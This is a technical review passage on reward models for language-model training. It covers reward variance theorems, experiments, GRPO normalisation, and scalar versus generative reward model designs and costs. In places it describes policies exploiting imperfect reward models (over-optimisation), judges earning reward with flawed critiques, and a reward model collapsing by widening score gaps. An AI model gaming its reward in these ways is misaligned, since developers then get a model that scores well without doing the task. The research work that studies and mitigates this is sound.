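The first theorem sets a minimum training time. If t is the time that policy gradient needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by some chosen amount, then

t ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average runs over the training prompts and uses the policy as it was before training. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters. The bound applies both to the reward model's scores and to the ground truth reward, meaning the quality that the reward model is supposed to track. Razin and colleagues prove it by showing that low variance makes the gradient small at the start and also limits how fast it can change. Without that limit, the gradient might grow quickly once training began.

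The variances of the two reward models in the example differ by a factor of 100. The cube root of 100 is about 4.6, so the minimum training time is about 4.6 times as long with the second model. The actual time may be much longer than the minimum. Without a KL penalty, training with the second model would take ten times as long, because each update is a tenth of the size.

The second theorem is that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in ground truth reward, while some almost completely inaccurate one produces the same gain quickly. The accurate model constructed in the proof puts every answer in the right order but gives them all nearly the same score. The inaccurate model gives a single good answer a score of 1 and the rest scores near zero, in reverse order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2 per cent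 of pairs correctly, all of them pairs that include the good answer. Training still moves the policy towards that answer, in a time proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that the starting policy writes it.

An accurate reward model can give nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes and still have a wide range overall, if it gives a very high score to an excellent answer that the policy almost never writes. So the squeezed scores are not always a matter of scale, which a developer could undo by multiplying. A reward model that separates expert answers from weak ones but hardly distinguishes among the weak ones would have this problem with a weak policy. The theorem also compares only how long training takes to reach a given gain. A policy trained with the inaccurate model ends up repeating one good answer, which may be far from the best one.

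According to the third theorem, different starting policies need different reward models. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, one with a diagram and one with a proof. The first reward model gives the diagram a score of 1 and everything else −1, and the second does the same for the proof. A policy that draws the diagram a fifth of the time and writes the proof once in a million attempts has a reward variance of 0.64 with the first model and about 0.000004 with the second, so its minimum training time is about 54 times as long with the second. For a policy with these two probabilities swapped, the second model is the better choice, even if both policies start out equally good. A benchmark with fixed answers can't measure this difference, because it gives a reward model the same score regardless of which policy the model will train.

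All three theorems assume very small training steps and exact gradients, which require averaging over every possible answer instead of sampling a few. The second and third also assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer to each prompt. Such a policy learns nothing about one answer from another, whereas a language model that learns to write one clear explanation will probably write other clear explanations too. The theorems therefore prove that these failures are possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often they occur.

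### An experiment with six reward models

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on 8,284 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a simulated ground truth. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training prompts whose answer pairs were on-policy, meaning sampled from the starting policy. The other prompts kept their off-policy answers from UltraFeedback.

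They built a sixth reward model to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. It used ArmoRM's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This left the ranking of the answers to each prompt unchanged but made the scores within each of those prompts almost equal.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
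| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Built for perfect accuracy and low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The team trained policies with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, in this case just one. After one epoch, which in their software covered about half the prompts, they compared the properties of the six reward models with the gain in ground truth reward. The correlation with the gain was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. On-policy accuracy did little better, at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

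Variance correlated even more strongly, at 0.98, with the rise in the reward model's own scores. This correlation is partly arithmetic, because a given change in the policy raises scores more when they are more widely spread within each prompt.

One of the six reward models was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, and in such a small set one extreme case has a large influence on the result. The negative correlations therefore don't mean that accuracy does harm. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and reward gain can change depending on which reward models are compared.

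Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy also give the same order, as the table shows, so the main experiment can't show which of the two matters except through the sixth, artificial model. The published rank correlations are consistent with only one ordering of the gains. The model with 50 per cent on-policy pairs came first, followed by the one with 75 per cent, the one with 100 per cent, which had the highest variance, and the one with 25 per cent. The artificial model came fifth, ahead of the trained model with no on-policy pairs.

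Evidence from a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, is weaker. In four further sets of runs, the correlation between variance and the ground truth gain ranged from 0.26 to 0.41. Averaging variance with accuracy gave correlations from 0.29 to 0.89.

In one of those sets, the team divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance, so every model had the same average variance and the first theorem's bound no longer favoured any of them. If variance alone determined how fast the policy improved, the original variances should then have stopped predicting the gain. Their correlation with the gain fell only from 0.41 to 0.28, while the correlation between on-policy accuracy and the gain rose from 0.29 to 0.42. With six reward models in each set, this is weak evidence at most, but it suggests that part of the apparent effect of variance comes from something that accompanies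 it, such as better ranking of the policy's own answers.

Oddly, in the first couple of epochs, training with some of the imperfect reward models raised the ground truth reward faster than training directly on ArmoRM, which supplied that ground truth. ArmoRM's normalised variance was only 0.256, so about three-quarters of the spread in its scores came from differences between prompts. But over the full six epochs, or about three passes through the prompts, the imperfect models' gains levelled off sooner than ArmoRM's, and Razin and colleagues warn that over-optimisation can reverse the imperfect models' gains.

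### The same reward models with different policies

To test the third theorem, Razin and colleagues took four public reward models with very different RewardBench scores and used each to train six policies. They first fine-tuned four of the policies on UltraFeedback, and the other two were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2. The table gives each reward model's RewardBench score, then the average gain in ground truth reward over three runs for each policy.

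| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
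| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best choice for Llama-3.2-1B and the worst for its instruction-tuned version. Since the two policies differ only in their fine-tuning, this is good evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy. That doesn't mean benchmark scores are useless, because the reward model with the highest RewardBench score gave the largest gain for four of the six policies, although the differences in the last row are no larger than the variation between runs.

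Variance alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a reward model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, but it gave the smallest gain for four of them and the second smallest for the other two. When it trained Llama-3.2-1B, its own scores rose by 0.90, compared with 0.48 to 0.74 for the other reward models, but the ground truth reward improved no more than it did with the others. RM-Gemma-2B changed the policy a lot, but often in the wrong direction, and its on-policy accuracy was the lowest of the four for every policy.

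### Errors that speed up training

Variance describes the spread of all the scores at once. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, from the same group at Princeton, looks at which individual mistakes in a reward model matter. Its theory covers the simplified case of one prompt with a fixed list of answers. If the answers have nothing in common, training raises an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, at a rate of

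probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Many errors are benign under this rule. If an answer's wrong score is still below the policy's average, training makes the answer less likely anyway, and the exact score hardly matters unless the answer was the best one available. Ranking two poor answers in the wrong order can therefore lower a reward model's accuracy without affecting the policy. A wrong score is also benign for an answer that the policy almost never writes, because the low probability multiplies the whole expression. But the guarantee for rare answers weakens exponentially as training goes on. It also doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, where a large N can produce a rare answer with an inflated score, like the tornado sentence in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

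The best-known harmful error is a top score for a bad answer, which leads to over-optimisation. A middling score for a bad answer can also do harm if the policy already produces that answer often. The policy can get stuck on the answer for a long time, even though the score is too low to make it the final target.

By the same logic, an error can be beneficial. Suppose a prompt has a best answer worth 1, a mediocre answer worth 0.8 and a bad answer worth −1, and the starting policy writes them 1, 60 and 39 per cent of the time. If the reward model scores all three correctly, the policy's average score is 0.10. The logits then change at these rates:

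best answer: 0.01 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.009

mediocre answer: 0.60 × (0.8 − 0.10) = 0.42

bad answer: 0.39 × (−1 − 0.10) = −0.43

The mediocre answer's logit grows about 47 times as fast as the best answer's. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer at first becomes even rarer. Eventually the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, so its average score is close to 0.8. The best answer's advantage is then only 0.2, and each update multiplies that by the answer's tiny probability, so training nearly stops.

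Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The policy's average score is then −0.98, so the best answer's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.98, or about 0.02, while the other two logits fall slightly. The best answer therefore gains probability from the first step. In the paper's simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the policy likewise stalled on the mediocre answer when the scores were correct and went directly to the best answer when they were wrong.

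The theorem behind this compares the time needed to get close to the best possible reward with correct scores and with the error. If p is the starting probability of the best answer, the time with correct scores is at least proportional to p^(−14/13), and the time with the error is at most proportional to 1/p. The difference between these bounds grows without limit as p shrinks, but their ratio grows slowly. Making the best answer a million times rarer multiplies the ratio by only about 2.9. The simulated delays may be much longer than this proven minimum.

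This result also shows a weakness in using reward variance as a test, since high variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast training. In the worked example, the correct scores train more slowly than the scores with the error, even though their variance at the start is about 20 times higher (0.77 against 0.04). The paper proves that the same is true of its own construction, and explains that the variance collapses during training as the policy settles on the mediocre answer. This doesn't contradict Razin and colleagues' first theorem, which gives only a minimum time.

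It is unclear how often language models get stuck in this way. The theorem assumes that the best and mediocre answers have nothing in common, whereas a good explanation and a mediocre one usually share most of their content. The paper also finds that when the answers have similar features, making the mediocre one more likely can make the best one more likely too. If they are similar enough, the policy may even need credit for the mediocre answer to reach the best one. The paper proposes a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy and recommends caution about giving partial credit in tasks with checkable answers.

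### Whether GRPO removes the variance problem

Multiplying a reward model's scores by a constant above one raises their variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this didn't change the trends. They suggest that when the true gradient is small, an estimate from a few sampled answers is mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too. Their optimiser, Adam, may also be part of the reason. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so multiplying all rewards by a constant does little except weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. The theorems assume plain gradient steps, without this scaling.

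GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method, makes a more thorough correction. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example with three answers, scores of −1, 0 and 1 and scores of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the two reward models train the policy identically. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by the square root of the reward variance. This division cancels the factor that made the gradient small in Wang and colleagues' bound.

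With GRPO, the artificial reward model in the main experiment should also train a policy almost exactly as ArmoRM does. It differs from ArmoRM only by a factor of 0.001 on half of the prompts, and dividing by the standard deviation within each prompt removes that factor. Razin and colleagues didn't test this. They ran GRPO only with the public reward models, and with two answers per prompt. With two answers, the standard formula always gives the higher-scoring answer one fixed positive value and the other a fixed negative value, so the size of the gap between their scores has no effect.

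Even so, the best reward model depended on the policy. With GRPO, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the smallest gain of the four reward models for Pythia-1B (0.067, against 0.131 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B) and the largest for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (0.159). Differences in the size of the scores can't explain this if the formula has removed them. On-policy accuracy can't explain it either, since it was 0.700 for both reward models on Pythia-1B's answers. These results give some support, independent of variance, to the broader claim that a reward model's value depends on the policy, though they come from small policies and three runs per combination.

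GRPO also creates a problem when scores are noisy, as those from learned reward models are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the answer's true value plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it makes up about 1 per cent of the variance in scores on a prompt where the true values have a standard deviation of 1, but 80 per cent where they have a standard deviation of only 0.05. GRPO divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which gives both prompts the same spread, so the policy learns as much from the second as from the first. Without this division, the second prompt's scores would have about a ninth of the spread of the first's. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved results with noisy learned rewards and made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong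 rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation can help when rewards are exact. Ge and colleagues trained models on two sets of maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation worked better than dividing by one figure for all prompts or not dividing at all. At 7 billion parameters, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. They argue that the gradient on low-variance prompts also changes more slowly as the policy moves, so larger steps are safe there, and that the benefit depends on prompts differing in their variance.

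The division also changes the policy's training objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weights for right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, GRPO gives a small improvement on that prompt a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). The same improvement therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt that the policy gets right 99 per cent or 1 per cent of the time as on one that it gets right half the time. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, weights all improvements equally.

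Rescaling doesn't help when the policy almost never writes the answer that the reward model scores highest. In the example with the diagram and the proof, the policy writes the proof once in a million attempts, so a group of 16 answers will almost never include it. All 16 then have the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing about answer quality from that prompt. GRPO can correct for bunched scores if the small differences between them are reliable, but it doesn't fix the third theorem's worst case. Fixing that would take a different starting policy or a reward model that also distinguishes among the answers the policy does write.

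### Where accuracy is still needed

Razin and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N sampling, a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for any policy and any N. Such a model always ranks the best of the policy's N answers first, and no selection rule can do better than that. A developer who only wants to filter answers can therefore ignore variance.

In policy-gradient training, the reward model's accuracy matters more as the run goes on. In the main experiment, policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given ground truth reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. The reward model needs to be accurate on the policy's own answers. Of the five reward models, the one trained without on-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy (0.762) but the lowest on-policy accuracy (0.587). Razin and colleagues found that reward models with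 this combination trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

Scoring a reward model together with a policy takes more work than running a fixed benchmark, although measuring variance takes only a modest amount. Razin and colleagues sampled 5,000 answers, fewer than the 7,000 or so that a scalar model scores on RewardBench 2, and variance requires no labels. On-policy accuracy requires judgements of the policy's own answers. Getting these from ArmoRM, the simulated ground truth in these experiments, took almost no work, but a developer without a simulated ground truth would need new human judgements for each starting policy. The policy also changes during training, so both measurements can go out of date before the run ends.

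## The view that learned reward models should be improved: scalar and generative designs

Developers have to choose a kind of reward model for any policy they plan to train. Some researchers want to keep the scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, and improve the data it learns from. Others want a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving its verdict, because they expect the written reasoning to help it catch mistakes that a scalar model misses.

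### Why one number is attractive

A scalar reward model scores an answer in one forward pass through the network, and the hardware can process all the tokens in parallel. A generative reward model processes the same text, then generates its assessment one token at a time, with another pass for each.

The difference matters because training needs many scores. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages. In the reasoning, coding and instruction-following stages, each training step samples between 4,096 and 8,192 answers. A reward model that wrote 500 tokens about each of 8,192 answers would produce about 4 million tokens per step. The team did use a language model as a judge when training the policy to search the web. That judge had to grade 512 attempts per step, so they chose one with 32 billion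 parameters and kept a stronger judge for the final evaluation.

By 2025, scalar reward models seemed to have stopped improving. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and a set of newer benchmarks. Raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently raise scores on the newer benchmarks. Several groups had tried new loss functions on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and all of their versions had a lower average score than the plain one. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had nearly the same training data. Liu and colleagues concluded that the problem was the data rather than the design.

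### Better data for the same design

To test this, the Skywork team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and filtered them in two stages.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but they had to make the final decision themselves. The team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and used the results to decide which data to add next. For every pair that the reward model ranked incorrectly, the team retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs it ranked correctly, the team retrieved fewer, down to one if the model gave the right label a probability of 90 per cent. Several language models then voted on the labels of the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.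 Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

The second stage was automated. The team kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its label. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair again. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs and used its agreement as a further filter, leaving about 26 million pairs.

The team trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, averaged 85.8 per cent on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 per cent, and Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2. The largest gains came on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the worse answer may have the more attractive style. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5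 per cent there, and the older 70-billion-parameter model scored 54.0.

Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the process mattered, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve on the reward model they had started with, but 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. In a single round of the first stage, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for filtering by people. In another experiment, annotators improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and by 3.2 with the full protocol and its tools.

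This is strong evidence that careful labelling helps, but the base model matters too. The team trained a Qwen3 model of the same size on the same 26 million pairs, and it averaged 79.3 per cent, 6.5 points below the Llama model. The choice of base model therefore made about twice as much difference as the full annotation protocol did in the small experiment. The top scores also need caution. The Llama model's 96.4 per cent on RewardBench is higher than the share of correct labels that *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* estimates for that benchmark, so the model may have learned some of the benchmark's labelling mistakes from public data.

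Scalar models also do worse on problems that take several steps to check. On JudgeBench, whose pairs test knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, the scalar Llama model scored 80.0 per cent, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.2 per cent at its highest effort setting. The Llama model did better on knowledge (76.6 against 67.5) and slightly better on maths, but it judged only 78.6 per cent of the coding pairs correctly, while o3-mini judged all of them correctly.

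### A scalar model in a 2026 training recipe

In September 2026, the Amazon team still chose a scalar reward model for the last stage of training Rufus-Air. They used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as released and collected no new human labels. The model was used to make the final answers concise, helpful and harmless, qualities that no program can check.

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily they thought each reward could be exploited. They put this stage last so that the policy would spend the least time training against the riskiest reward. Maths and code, where a program can check the answer, came first.

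They also found that the reward model was reliable on only some kinds of prompt. A wide margin between the scores of existing answers was a poor guide to which prompts were safe to train on. On existing answers from HelpSteer3, a varied dataset with complex instructions, the reward model scored preferred answers far above rejected ones (9.60 against 2.95 on average). But it could not score the policy's own answers consistently, and the reward rose slowly during training while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team also ruled out prompts with many constraints and prompts for agents, because the reward model could not detect whether an answer met all the requirements. They settled on 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's older helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the average gap was smaller (−4.23 against −8.41).

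The recipe also needed a length penalty, which lowers the score of an over-long answer only if that score is positive.

### Repairing a scalar model's faults

One way to make a scalar model harder to exploit is to train several and compare their scores. An ensemble of this kind might have five reward models that learned from the same pairs but started from different random settings. They tend to agree on familiar answers and disagree on strange ones, so disagreement is a warning sign. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested two ways of using it in the simulated set-up that Gao and colleagues introduced, and found that both reduced over-optimisation. One takes the lowest of the scores. The other takes

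average score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer.

Suppose five models score a sensible answer at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and a bizarre one at 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The bizarre answer has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, because one model badly overrates it. Both rules rank the sensible answer higher. Its lowest score is 0.9, against 0.4 for the bizarre answer, and with λ at 0.5, the second rule gives it about 1.0, against about 0.2.

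An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If all five models learn from the same pairs to overrate length, their scores will agree despite the error. Running five models also takes five times as much compute as running one, although five forward passes are still far fewer than the hundreds that a written assessment takes.

Another remedy is to keep training the reward model while the policy trains. A developer can collect new human comparisons as the policy changes, but that is slow and expensive. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose a method called SAVE that needs no new labels. It gives the reward model a second output, which estimates the average score of the policy's answers to a given prompt. At each step the policy writes a group of answers, and SAVE drops those that score too close to the average to count as high or low. It then trains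 the reward model to push the remaining high scores further above the average and the low scores further below it. The updated reward model scores the answers again, and the policy trains on the new scores.

The team started from a 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that averaged 76.0 per cent on six benchmarks. SAVE raised this to 77.3 with one policy and 76.7 with another. Not all of the gain came from following the policy as it changed, since extra training on ordinary stored pairs gave 76.4 and SAVE with the stronger policy frozen gave 76.5. One of the larger gains, from 69.2 to 71.4 on JudgeBench, is a difference of about eight of that benchmark's 350 pairs.

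SAVE also has a weakness in principle, because its labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model overrates rambling answers, SAVE will treat them as good examples and raise their scores further. The method can make a mostly correct reward model more decisive on new kinds of answer, but it has no outside information to correct a confident mistake.

Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, blame the final step of the scalar design, where the model reduces everything it has computed about an answer to one number. They show cases in which a reward model gives nearly the same score to opposite answers despite having clearly different internal states for them. Their method uses those internal states to pull the scores of similar answers within a group closer together. If two answers have identical internal states but noisy scores of 1 and 0, the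 method at its standard strength changes the scores to 0.67 and 0.33. If the internal states are very different, it leaves the scores almost unchanged. This reduces noise with little overhead, but like an ensemble, it can't remove an error that affects all similar answers alike.

### How a generative model reaches a verdict

The simplest generative reward model is a language model with a prompt that asks which of two answers is better. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes two versions. In one, the model gives its verdict immediately, as the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that stand for the two answers. In the other, it first writes out its reasoning.

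*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the written reasoning a fixed structure. The model first classifies the prompt as a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, such as a maths problem, it works out its own solution and checks the two answers against it. For a chat task, it writes a list of weighted criteria for that prompt and explains the weights. It then compares the answers, quoting or summarising the relevant parts, and ends with a verdict of A or B.

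In one RM-R1 example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Answer B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor. RM-R1 weights accuracy at 40 per cent, comprehensiveness at 30, clarity at 20 and helpfulness at 10. It rates some of A's symptoms, including skin lesions and loss of vision, as atypical of the disease and picks B, as the annotators had. An earlier version, trained without example reasoning, had described A as relevant and well organised.

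A developer can read this assessment and see why B won, which a scalar score doesn't allow. The developer can also see that part of the reasoning was doubtful, even though the verdict matched the label. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, and loss of vision is a recognised complication.

### Training a reward model by reinforcement learning

A language model with a good prompt is only moderately good at judging answers, so Chen and colleagues trained their judge, RM-R1, in two stages. In the first, they showed a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a prompt, two answers and the correct label, and had it explain why the preferred answer was better. They trained RM-R1 to imitate about 8,700 of these explanations.

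RM-R1 then applies reinforcement learning to the reward model. For each labelled pair, the model writes several assessments. An assessment gets a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, and GRPO makes the successful ones more likely. A KL penalty keeps the model close to where it started. No one grades the reasoning, so the method works with the same preference pairs that a scalar model learns from.

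On RewardBench, their 32-billion-parameter base model scored 85.8 per cent before any training. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5, adding the criteria and prompt sorting raised it to 90.8, and starting with the example explanations raised it to 91.4. Chen and colleagues call reinforcement learning alone insufficient, but it supplied about two-thirds of the gain on this benchmark. But training was less stable without the examples, and in a run with a smaller model the reward dropped sharply near the end.

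RM-R1's base model, trained on the same pairs to give a verdict without reasoning, averaged 77.4 per cent over three benchmarks, while RM-R1 averaged 81.2. Most of the difference came from RMB, where the scores were 65.9 and 73.0. On RewardBench, reasoning added only half a point.

Other projects follow a similar plan. *Think-RM* (2025) also starts with example reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning, but its verdict can be a signed number showing how strong the preference is. *GRAM-R²* (2025) uses self-training because written explanations are expensive to collect from people.

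The weakness of this training method is that a verdict has only two possible values, so a judge that guesses will match the preference label half the time. In a maths problem with an open-ended answer, faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right result. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared generated critiques with human-written ones. Even for strong models, 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. Every such case receives a full reward in training, so the model learns to repeat the flawed reasoning.

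These figures may be somewhat too high, because a critique can differ from the human one and still be sound. The team checked their comparison method against only 49 hand-labelled examples, and the versions using Gemini were right on 80 to 94 per cent of them.

To fix this, they add a bonus when a correct verdict comes with a critique that makes the same main points as the human one. Human critiques are scarce, so they train another model to predict the bonus for pairs without a human critique. This model outputs a single number, so a scalar reward model ends up supervising the generative one.

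### From verdicts to rewards

Policy-gradient training needs a score for each answer, but RM-R1 only picks the better of two answers. The direct solution is to compare every pair of answers and score each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins. If the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, as it might with GRPO, an answer that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group size. Eight answers make 28 pairs and 16 make 120, and each comparison requires a written assessment. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to reduce the number. A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons. Comparing every answer with one reference answer needs only about as many comparisons as there are answers, though nobody has measured precisely how much accuracy this loses. A third option is to compare each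 answer with a fixed number of rivals. In one set-up, each of eight answers meets four rivals, which takes 32 comparisons. That is more than the 28 needed to compare every pair, but this method would need fewer comparisons than full pairing in larger groups.

Converting wins into scores also discards how much better one answer is than another. If the verdicts are consistent, the eight answers always get scores of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the best answer is brilliant or barely better than the worst. Every prompt then has the same reward variance. This keeps the scores from bunching together, but noise can count as much as real differences in quality, as it can when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

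Some generative models don't compare answers in pairs. A listwise model ranks or scores a whole group of answers at once, but an answer's score can then change depending on what else is in the group. *RRC* (2026) also builds rewards from rankings, and argues that this gives policy training a higher ceiling than scalar scores do. A pointwise model assesses one answer in writing and then scores it, so eight answers need only eight assessments. It is difficult to train because preference datasets record which of two answers was better, and asking people to give each answer a reliable mark out of ten costs more.

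Song and colleagues found a way to train a pointwise model, IRPM, from preference pairs. IRPM writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10, and it assesses each answer in a training pair four times. Suppose the rejected answer gets 5, 6, 6 and 7, an average of 6, and the preferred answer gets 8, 7, 7 and 5. The first three assessments of the preferred answer earn +1 for scoring above 6, and the fourth earns −1. Assessments of the rejected answer earn +1 if they score it below the preferred answer's average. If annotators marked the preferred answer as much better, the gap must be at least one point to earn +1.

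The team also tried giving the model more reward for larger gaps between its scores. Training collapsed because the model could always increase its reward by widening the gaps, even after it had the order right. Rewarding only the correct order fixed this.

### What the written reasoning costs

Song and colleagues measured the cost of three designs, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and run on the same hardware:

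| Reward model | Training it (hours) | Training a policy with it (hours) | Scoring time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 | 38 | 133 |
| RM-R1 (pairs) | 60 | 108 | 560 |
| IRPM (single answers) | 82 | 47 | 210 |

Scoring took about four times as long with RM-R1 as with the scalar model, and 1.6 times as long with IRPM. These ratios are much smaller than the models' token counts would suggest. They also understate the advantage of scalar models in practice, because the scalar model here was as large as the other two, and a developer can choose a much smaller one, as the Amazon team did. IRPM takes longest to train, but its faster scoring makes up the difference from RM-R1 within one policy run.

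A generative model can use extra computing to assess an answer several times and average the results. A scalar model would gain nothing from this, because it gives the same answer the same score every time. On four benchmarks, IRPM's average accuracy rose from 77.2 per cent with one assessment to 79.6 with two and 81.4 with eight. Much of this gain came from breaking ties. IRPM gave both answers in a pair exactly the same score in 8.2 per cent of cases with one assessment, but in only 0.5 per cent with eight. However, assessing each of eight answers eight times takes 64 assessments, more than twice the 28 needed to compare every pair once, so a developer who wants IRPM's highest accuracy has to give up its savings in computing.

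Another way to reduce computation is to reason only about difficult pairs. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (March 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that scalar models did better on the easy parts of RM-Bench and generative models on the hard parts. They built a hybrid that starts with a quick verdict: the model reads two answers, A and B, and the probabilities it gives "A" and "B" as its first token show which it prefers. If these probabilities are close and the model also gives noticeable probability to irrelevant tokens, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which triggers written reasoning. Otherwise, the program keeps the quick verdict.

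With 8 billion parameters, the model averaged 77.6 per cent on three benchmarks when it always gave quick verdicts and 84.2 per cent when it always reasoned. The hybrid scored 84.3 per cent and used 22.5 per cent fewer tokens than when the model always reasoned. The saving shrank as the pairs got harder, from 39 per cent on RewardBench to 6 per cent on JudgeBench, so a developer training a policy on difficult tasks would save few tokens. The hybrid also judges pairs, so it still needs many comparisons for each group of answers.

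### Which design scores higher

The table below compares scalar and generative reward models on the three benchmarks that the studies share. J1 is another generative model trained by reinforcement learning, and its results come from Song and colleagues' comparison.

| Reward model | Design | Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | Scalar | 26 million | 96.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 89.7 |
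| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 26 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Fast-slow hybrid, Qwen3 8B | Both | 20,000 | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Generative | 73,000 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 78.4 | 84.4 |
| J1, 32B | Generative | 22,000 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 85.1 |
| IRPM, 32B, eight assessments | Generative | 21,000 | 91.2 | 84.8 | 77.7 | 84.6 |

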